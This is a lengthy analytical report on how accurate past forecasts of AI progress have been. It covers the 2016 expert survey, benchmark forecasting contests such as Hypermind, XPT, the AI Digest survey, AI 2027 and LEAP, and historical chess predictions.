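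The real differences are probably smaller. Applying his stated rounding rule to his own table gives 0.24 for waits 1.5 times longer and 0.25 for waits 1.5 times shorter. His 0.27 seems to come from treating forecasts below 10% as zero, which he did not do for the original forecasts. The original forecasts are still the best, but by 0.03 or 0.04, and changing one or two verdicts could close that gap.

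There is no sign that the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI as a whole, which fits the totals of 9 expected and 10 met. But shifting every forecast by the same amount can only reveal an error that all the tasks share, not opposite errors in different subdomains.

### Did they know what would come first?

Levermore also shuffled the 32 forecasts among the tasks at random, so that the forecast for poker might be applied to writing a bestselling novel. If the researchers had known nothing about the order in which tasks would become feasible, their forecasts should have done no better than the shuffled ones. The shuffled forecasts did worse, scoring 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the researchers were generally right about which areas would move fastest.

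That was a single random reshuffle, which happened to score worse than average. The average over all possible reshuffles, calculated from his table, is 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts did. The researchers probably did know something, but the test is much weaker evidence of that than the gap between 0.21 and 0.31 suggests.

Different people answered the probability question, so their answers provide a partial check. On average, they gave a 50% chance within ten years to the ten tasks that Levermore judged to have been met, and 36% to the other 22. Some of this difference comes from four tasks that nearly everyone expected to be hard: proving publishable theorems, matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, writing a bestseller, and translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. Without these four, the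 average for the unmet tasks rises to 42%, so the researchers were better at picking out a few very distant tasks than at ordering the rest.

The researchers beat the shuffled forecasts but hardly beat a constant forecast of 31%. Shuffling puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, which the Brier score penalizes, while a constant forecast avoids that penalty. The researchers had some idea which tasks were more likely to be met, but they lost most of the benefit by giving too little probability to the tasks they thought unlikely. Even before rounding, the forecasts in the 10% group averaged only 17%, but a quarter of those tasks were met.

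### Text came early and games came late

Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. The table below gives some of the forecasts he based this on, with his verdicts.

| Task | 50% point (date question) | Chance within ten years (probability question) | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
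| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | 70% | Yes |
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 4 years | 90% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 5 years | 70% | No |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 5 years | 40% | No |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 10 years | 50% | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 years | 55% | No |
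| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years | 57.5% | No |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 5 years | 50% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 years | 50% | Yes |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 10 years | 50% | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical human | 10 years | 65% | Yes |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 7 years | 50% | No |
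| Write a history essay worth a high grade in high school | 7 years | 25% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 years | 5% | No |

For open-ended questions, Python and transcription, the waiting-time ratio is at most 0.65, since the researchers put the 50% point at ten years and labs needed no more than six and a half. For Angry Birds it is at least 1.4. Levermore judged what systems could do in February 2023, so his "no" for the Putnam competition doesn't show what they can do now. Too little time had passed by then to test whether that milestone would take longer than the 35 years forecast.

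Sorting all 32 tasks into rough groups shows where the errors were. The grouping is not Levermore's, and each group's expected number is the sum of its tasks' straight-line probabilities.

| Group | Tasks | Expected by the researchers | Judged met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, explanations and written text | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Code and algorithms | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
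| Speech | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Music | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Translation and phone banking | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |

The errors in text and games are large. If the forecasts had been right and the tasks independent, there would have been about a 4% chance of at most one success in the seven games, and less than a 1% chance of six successes out of eight in text and code. But the tasks were not independent. One good language model can answer simple questions, open-ended questions and questions with no agreed answer, so these three successes are closer to one surprise than to three.

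The evidence against the robotics forecasts is much weaker. The researchers gave the 5-kilometre race against human runners and the LEGO task only about a 14% chance each of being achieved by that point, so they expected both to fail. They gave laundry a 50% chance. Even if all three probabilities were correct, there would have been a 37% chance of no successes. Progress in robotics may well have been slower than experts expected, but this survey alone can't show it.

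The wording of the tasks could also explain part of the contrast between text and games. The game tasks mostly had objective criteria, such as beating the best human players or outperforming testers at every Atari game. Several of the text tasks had subjective ones, such as giving "good answers" to questions with no definite correct answer, like what causes the demographic transition. Levermore marked "no" for text tasks with more objective tests, such as writing an essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors or a novel that reaches the bestseller list. It would help to know how a second, independent judge would have marked the same list.

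Several of the game tasks also tested how quickly a program could learn. The Go task required a program to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. One of the Atari tasks allowed 20 minutes of practice, and another task allowed less than ten minutes with a randomly chosen computer game. The researchers may have correctly predicted how well AI would play games but underestimated how much practice it would need.

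Labs may also not have tried some of the tasks. A well-funded lab in 2022 probably had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds when it could work on a language model instead. Levermore's method would count a neglected task as late even if it was feasible. This problem probably affects games more than text or code, which were more lucrative, so the forecasts for games may have been better than they look. Neglect can't explain the errors in the forecasts for text, because a task can't be publicly demonstrated before it is feasible.

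A lack of expertise doesn't explain the pattern very well either. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that researchers who publish at NIPS and ICML represent machine learning and not AI as a whole, which might explain bad forecasts about robots. But learning to play Atari games was a machine-learning problem, and the survey cited recent machine-learning papers on it.

### The ten-year forecasts

The ten-year deadline passed in May and June 2026, so the probability question can now be scored too. Scoring it properly requires new verdicts on the 22 tasks that Levermore judged unmet. But the ten he judged met still count as met, and they already allow one comparison.

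The number of tasks the researchers expected AI to be able to do by mid-2026 depends on which survey question is used. For the probability question, the median ten-year probabilities add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks. The date question implies at least 18, if each task is counted at the highest probability whose forecast date had passed. Both totals are this report's calculations from medians published by AI Impacts. The number of tasks with at least an even chance varies more, from 16 with the probability question to 28 with the date question, and was 20 when Grace and colleagues combined the two.

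If Levermore's ten verdicts are right, people who answered the probability question forecast that three more tasks would become feasible between early 2023 and mid-2026, so they were too cautious if more than three did. People who answered the date question forecast at least eight more. A final count of 16 or more feasible tasks would therefore favour asking for dates, at least for forecasting the total, and would be the first real evidence from this survey on which wording works better.

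The total is not enough to judge the forecasts, since it was about right in 2023 while errors in text and games cancelled each other out. Tasks with extreme forecasts will be the most informative. Respondents to the date question gave phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task and laundry at least a 90% chance of being feasible by mid-2026, and Levermore judged that none of them had been met in 2023. Each one that is still infeasible adds at least 0.025 to these respondents' Brier score. Respondents to the probability question gave the Putnam competition and publishable theorems 5% each, and the bestseller 1%. Each of these tasks that AI could do by the deadline adds about 0.03 to their score.

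### How later surveys moved the dates

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts says almost all the questions were identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so readers can compare forecasts for the same task across those rounds.

AI Impacts reports that forecasts for most of the narrow tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The 50% point for writing a bestselling novel moved from 2049 in the combined 2016 forecast to around 2030 by 2023. The forecast for imitating a popular musician could not move much earlier, because the combined 2016 figure was already 10.8 years, or early 2027. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found at least a 50% chance by 2028 for that task and for some that were not on the 2016 list, including building a payment-processing website from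 scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model without help.

The forecast for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the year with a 50% chance of its arrival as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, in about eight and a half years.

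If the 2016 date had been unbiased, researchers surveyed since then should have been about as likely to move it earlier as later. The 19-year shift to an earlier date suggests that the 2016 respondents expected progress too late, though their successors could be the ones who are wrong. The population surveyed also changed, from two conferences in the 2016 survey to six venues in the 2024 survey, which had a response rate of only 10%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

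These revisions seem inconsistent with Levermore's finding of no overall bias. One possible explanation is that researchers did not weigh the 32 tasks equally when they revised their views. They probably learn more about general machine intelligence from a chatbot that answers almost any question than from a program that fails at Angry Birds, and the 2016 forecasts had underestimated how fast AI would progress on text.

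## How accurate were forecasts of test scores in language, mathematics and software?

To score the 2016 survey, Levermore had to decide for himself whether an AI system's answers were "good". Benchmark scores require much less judgement. Since 2021, several organisations have asked people to forecast the best score any AI system would reach on a named test by a stated date. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the accuracy of forecasts in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and a few other subdomains.

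The forecasts come from five sources. Hypermind is a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022. The AI Digest, a website, ran a public survey of predictions for 2025. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls experts and superforecasters every month. The table gives median forecasts where they exist. For the XPT, it gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

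| Forecasters | Test | Lead time | Score when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH (competition mathematics) | 9–11 months | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU (school and professional exams) | 9–11 months | – | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 9–11 months | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 9–11 months | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |
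| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU | 11 months | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH | About 2 years | – | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Higher than expected |
| XPT, 2022 | MMLU | About 2 years | – | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Higher than expected |
| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY (questions about long texts) | About 2 years | – | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Higher than expected |
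| XPT, 2022 | International Mathematical Olympiad gold | About 3 years | – | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Reached July 2025 |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | About 1 year | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | About 1 year | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | About 1 year | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
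| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer use) | About 1 year | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | About 1 year | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified | About 3 months | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, Hard (competitive programming) | About 1 year | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% task time horizon | About 8 months | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | At least 3.1 hours |

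The two LEAP questions are about the best result by the end of 2026, so their results can still rise but cannot fall.

### Four subdomains in one contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH test, commissioned the Hypermind contest. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four tests as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the forecasts for 2022 with the actual scores.

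The median forecast was 38 points too low in mathematics, 10 too low in general knowledge and 2 too low in video recognition. On the altered images it was 4 points too high. The mathematics and general knowledge results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, while the video and image results fell inside, though somewhat towards the edges. This resembles the 2016 survey, where AI progressed faster on text than researchers had expected. However, there is only one result per subdomain, and a small error on a vision test shows little forecasting skill if the scores hardly changed.

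The mathematics forecast looks even worse over the longer term. Forecasters expected scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found the last figure surprisingly high, since most people would score below 50% on the test. A system called Minerva reached 50.3% by June 2022. Progress that forecasters had expected to take nearly four years therefore took less than one, a waiting-time ratio of about 0.2.

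The one-year forecast of 12.7% was 38 points too low only because Minerva's result happened to come out on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Minerva's developers had published a day later, the forecast would have been nearly 6 points too high. Scores on a hard test can stay almost flat and then jump, and the accuracy of a forecast for a single date then depends mostly on whether the jump comes before or after that date.

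Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. They had little to gain, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some of their distributions could be. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety could draw any distribution, and still gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would exceed the 50.3% Minerva reached in 2022. Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, thought a better interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but not the MATH result.

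The misses were also common among forecasters. *Personal forecasting retrospective*, a contestant's review of his own record, reports that he ranked 70th of 146, slightly above average, despite two bad misses.

A reader of Steinhardt's post noted that scores on Lambada, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, a jump almost identical to the one on MATH. One example picked afterwards is little evidence that the jump on MATH was predictable, but the reader also made the good suggestion of collecting the histories of many tests to see how often scores jump in their first year or two. Few people had tried to improve on MATH by 2021, which was a reason to expect a wide range of outcomes.

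Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. He had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was too hard to be a useful test. He had no registered forecasts from researchers to check this against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, but nobody had measured their calibration in the first year, so it is hard to say that it improved.

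### The second year

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). By 30 June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus community gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Both results were close to the middle of the distributions, but two results can't establish that a forecaster is well calibrated.

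Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, a month longer, and could read Steinhardt's reasoning. They did well on MATH, with a narrower distribution that contained the result. On MMLU they missed badly again, and the result was far outside their distribution. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecasts, and he pointed out that combining two existing systems should already give about 74%. Some of them may never have updated their forecasts from the year before, as one reader suggested.

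Steinhardt had listed the improvements he expected on MATH and roughly how much each would add. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, and the actual gain was about 18. He later estimated that nearly half of the actual gain came from training a model on worked solutions, whereas he had been thinking more about changes in prompting. He had also forgotten that newer models would train on more data. He identified most of the sources of improvement correctly, but his forecast was close partly because errors in his breakdown cancelled out.

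Even when a forecast is about a benchmark score, people can disagree about how to resolve it. Soon after the June deadline, a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running computer code. Some readers wanted to count this score. Others objected that the contests the problems came from ban calculators, and that a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer. A rule about tools could therefore change the result by nearly 15 points, more than most of the forecasting errors in the table.

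### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts to debate and forecast again. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

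By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI. Across the three language and mathematics benchmarks and the Olympiad, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025, less than three years after the forecasting tournament closed.

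The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, giving the outcomes two to four times as much probability. If each published probability counts as one forecast, the experts' log score was better by about 1.5 bits per question. But the four outcomes are related. A stronger language model raises the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, so a group that expected strong language models would look good on all three.

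The experts' advantage may come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which helps in a fast-moving field, and not only from their knowledge of AI. They also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

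Participants knew that forecasters had been too cautious before. Steinhardt quotes one who cited the first-year MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Before the group discussions, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because many of them had not taken account of Minerva's 50.3%. Their final forecasts were considerably higher but still too low. The AI experts ended with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median was similar, but his range went up to 97.5%, and he thought the experts' range was too narrow.

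Metaculus forecasters also corrected their forecasts only partly. After the MATH surprise, they cut their expected wait for an AI gold medal at the Olympiad from ten years to seven, but AI reached gold-level performance in three.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores AI would achieve on five tests by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. The group was unusually bullish about AI, with half of all respondents expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

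Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. (Respondents also forecast companies' revenue, risk ratings and public concern about AI, with more mixed results.)

The ranking of these errors changes when they are compared with how much scores rose during the year. Cybench scores rose 47 points, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 47 points, and the median forecast's error was 57% smaller than that. On OSWorld, the median forecast's error was 74% smaller than that of a no-change forecast. SWE-bench Verified rose only 9 points from the updated starting score of 71.7%, so the median forecast's error of 7 points was just 23% smaller. By this measure, respondents forecast software repair less accurately than cybersecurity, even though their cybersecurity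 error was nearly three times as large.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. For Cybench, Epoch AI's analysis identifies two likely mistakes. Some respondents said that the test was hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many also believed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well in hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny. These questions can resolve only on reported scores, so the respondents may have judged the models' hacking skills better than the 20-point error suggests.

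On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that coding suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were optimising their models for this test. Some added that scores usually rise quickly once a test is half solved. Epoch AI's analyst still finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. He doubts that faulty problems were responsible, because the analyses he cites estimate that only 5–10% of the problems are faulty. If the true share is much higher, the respondents may have judged the models' abilities correctly but failed to allow for faulty problems limiting the scores.

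Forecasters disagreed about what OSWorld required. Those with high forecasts expected companies to solve it with enough engineering effort. Those with low forecasts thought it required skill with images, which language models were weak at, but systems can do many of the tasks without processing images of the screen. Some people put less thought into their RE-Bench forecasts. A score of 1 on that test matches human experts, and a few people forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82.

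The overall FrontierMath forecast of 40% was close to the result because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. Epoch AI's analyst also overestimated the score. In May 2025 he expected it to be clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He attributes his mistake partly to reading too much into o3 and partly to assuming that models would solve the problems in the order that people find them hard.

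Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and two other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and its reported result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis was first published. OpenAI itself measured the starting score on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured the final one. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was 18.7%, so the real gain over the year was probably about 22 points, not the 17 that the table implies.

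Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average of about 81% is very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts, although the OSWorld figure may predate the revised score. These figures cover hundreds of ranges but only five results, so they are weaker evidence of good calibration than they appear. They still compare well with the Hypermind contest, in which two of the first four results fell outside 90% intervals.

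### AI 2027 was too fast

AI 2027 also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It forecast that the best score would rise 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but the score rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A forecast of no change would have been much closer. Relative to the progress that occurred, this was the worst error in the table, even though the forecast had one of the shortest lead times.

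The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario forecast, so things took roughly one and a half times as long as predicted. The scenario overestimated the speed of progress, whereas the Hypermind and XPT forecasts underestimated it.

The AI Futures Project graded its own work. It averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally would have given a more flattering mean of 75% or median of 84%.

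They were more generous about the task time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time it takes a skilled person. The horizon at 80% success grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. But the graph originally published with the scenario contained an error and showed much faster growth. Actual growth was 0.66 times the pace in that graph. The group discloses both numbers. The 0.66 figure is the fairer score for the forecast as people saw it, because the graph would have misled anyone who relied on it. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging the model behind the forecast.

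A scenario is also hard to score because it describes one path and doesn't give the probability of, for example, a test score of 80% or 90%. Nobody can therefore calculate a Brier score or check its calibration. The pace measure can, however, be used directly to revise the scenario. Slowing the scenario to 65% of its original pace would move its transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

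### LEAP's experts were too slow again

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers as well as superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the institute asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030.

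This surprise is weaker evidence than the one on MATH because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, and going from three to five is a much smaller change than going from 7% to 33%. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 5% of the time. The question also records only the best score of any system, so lucky runs raise the result and unlucky ones don't lower it. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by less than the headline result suggests. They should also have allowed for luck in such a small test.

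The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon is harder to excuse. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert expected AI systems to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, over 80% of the rise that experts expected in eight months had happened, and the public's median was already too low. The experts' forecast can still be right only if progress almost stops for the rest of the year.

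The central trajectory in the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model implies a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. That is 35 times the LEAP experts' median. The group no longer expects progress to be that fast, but few other AI forecasts for a single year differ by so much on a quantity that somebody will measure.

### Have forecasters improved?

The average error of the median forecasts did not fall much between 2021 and 2025, from 13.5 points on the four Hypermind tests to 10.1 on the four AI Digest tests with percentage scores. The 2025 survey is often seen as encouraging because its medians look much better than the 2021 forecast of 12.7% for MATH. But without MATH, the Hypermind forecasters' average error was only 5.5 points. Calibration seems to have improved more than accuracy, though the AI Digest respondents were also forecasting tests on which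 scores moved a long way.

Shorter lead times can't explain the improvement. The Hypermind forecasters looked 9 to 11 months ahead and the AI Digest's respondents about a year. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was further off than the survey's, even though its lead time was about a quarter as long. The XPT's poor results were on forecasts two to three years ahead, and the longer horizon may have made its questions harder. But Prieto's analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI, done for Open Philanthropy, found no strong evidence that forecasters did worse on questions due in about two years than on those due within a year.

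Learning explains some of the differences in accuracy. Hypermind's forecasters missed hugely on MATH, then made a good forecast a year later at about the same lead time. What they learned may have been specific to MATH, since the platform missed MMLU in both years. The XPT's participants had read about the first MATH miss and still guessed too low. By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had published the XPT's AI results, but the LEAP experts were still too cautious, which suggests that forecasters had not learned a general lesson about underestimating AI.

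The choice of respondents probably matters too. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030. The median LEAP expert, using a somewhat different definition, expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The first group might well forecast higher test scores. Within the AI Digest survey, people with earlier dates tended to give higher forecasts, but they were no more accurate. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts on the five tests, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Higher forecasts would have been more accurate in 2022, but less accurate for SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

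Following the field closely does not reliably prevent forecasting errors either. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blogger's review of her own predictions, acknowledges that her mid-January forecast of METR's 50% horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March. She also predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She first thought this prediction had failed too, but decided after a closer look that the result was more ambiguous.

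Another explanation, which fits the record at least as well as any of these, is that forecasters have done worst on tests that AI systems had barely begun to solve. They underestimated progress on MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro when the best scores on both were about 7%, and early respondents underestimated progress on FrontierMath when the best score was 2%. Some forecasts improved after scores jumped. Once Minerva had reached 50% on MATH, the one-year forecasts for June 2023 were good, although the XPT's forecasts for 2024 were still too low. FrontierMath forecasts were closer once o3 had reached 24%, though slightly too high. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, where systems could already solve 72% of the problems, were also too high. Cybench and OSWorld fit this explanation less well, since systems had made real progress on both and forecasters still guessed too low.

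If this is right, the differences between subdomains may partly reflect where scores stood in each test's range. Forecasts in mathematics and general knowledge have mostly been too low, while those in software have been both too high and too low. But the mathematics forecasts include two tests with scores near the bottom of the range, and the largest overestimates in software come from a single test with scores near the top. Mathematics may be no harder to forecast than programming when scores are at a similar point in the range.

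## How accurate were forecasts about games and speech recognition?

Most benchmarks last only a few years before AI systems get close to the top score, so they can't be used to test long-range forecasts. Chess and speech recognition have longer records. Researchers were predicting a computer chess champion in the 1950s, and in five survey rounds since 1997, speech researchers have predicted when the same twelve statements would come true.

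### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their reasons, which were the machines already in use and the speed of research. They had little evidence on chess itself, only that several computers had been programmed with the rudiments of the game.

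IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The wait was 40 years instead of the predicted ten, a waiting-time ratio of 4. Deep Blue won a match, not the title, so on a strict reading the event still hasn't happened. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. For chess, that is defensible only if one ignores the ten-year deadline.

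John McCarthy, another founder of the field, made a similar mistake in 1968. After losing a game to David Levy, a strong Scottish player, he predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that none would, and other researchers later joined McCarthy's side and more than doubled the stake, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3.5–1.5. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* dates the first computer victories over top human players to the late 1980s, so McCarthy's forecast was about ten years too early at most.

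Levy was then too pessimistic himself. In a 1973 passage quoted by PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange website, he speculated that no program would become an International Master before 2000 and said an electronic world champion belonged to science fiction. The program Deep Thought reached the higher level of grandmaster in 1988. That took 15 years rather than the 27 or more he had expected, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is below 0.6.

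Levy made his forecast because he thought programmers had made no conceptual progress in over two decades. He may have been right, but this mattered less than he thought. Around 1969 programmers had largely stopped trying to make their programs pick out promising moves, and relied on computing power to examine all of them. Chess had become what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", and the remaining progress could come from faster computers.

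### How ratings gave a date

None of these forecasters used a measurement of how strong programs were. Chess has a good one, the Elo rating, which tournament organisers calculate from players' results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the rating predicts her average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. A given gap produces the same expected score anywhere on the scale, so a rise from 1,400 to 1,600 is comparable with a rise from 2,400 to 2,600. The scale also has no maximum, whereas scores on a percentage test must level off near 100.

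If programs gain roughly the same number of points each year and the champion's rating hardly changes, the date when they draw level follows from a division:

Years to parity = (champion's rating − best program's rating) / points gained per year

Suppose the best program is rated 2,300, the champion is rated 2,800, and programs gain 50 points a year. The best program will match the champion in ten years. If programs actually gain 40 points a year, it will take twelve and a half years, so a forecast with a fairly large error in the rate of improvement can still give a useful date.

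There was also a reason to expect a steady gain. Faster computers can look further ahead, and in the early 1980s each doubling of speed added about 100 points, so a computer that doubled in speed every two years would gain about 50 points a year. But in the late 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that looking further ahead helped less once ratings passed about 2,000. Someone extending the trend line in 1980 could not be sure it would stay straight for another 800 points.

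Hsu, who led the design of Deep Blue's chips, plotted ratings against search depth in conference slides. His chart runs from Belle through Deep Thought to a "target zone" for Deep Blue above Kasparov's rating. The slides also mention the 1997 match, so they are not evidence of a forecast made in advance. But they suggest that the trend held partly because IBM's engineers were building a machine to reach a particular point on it.

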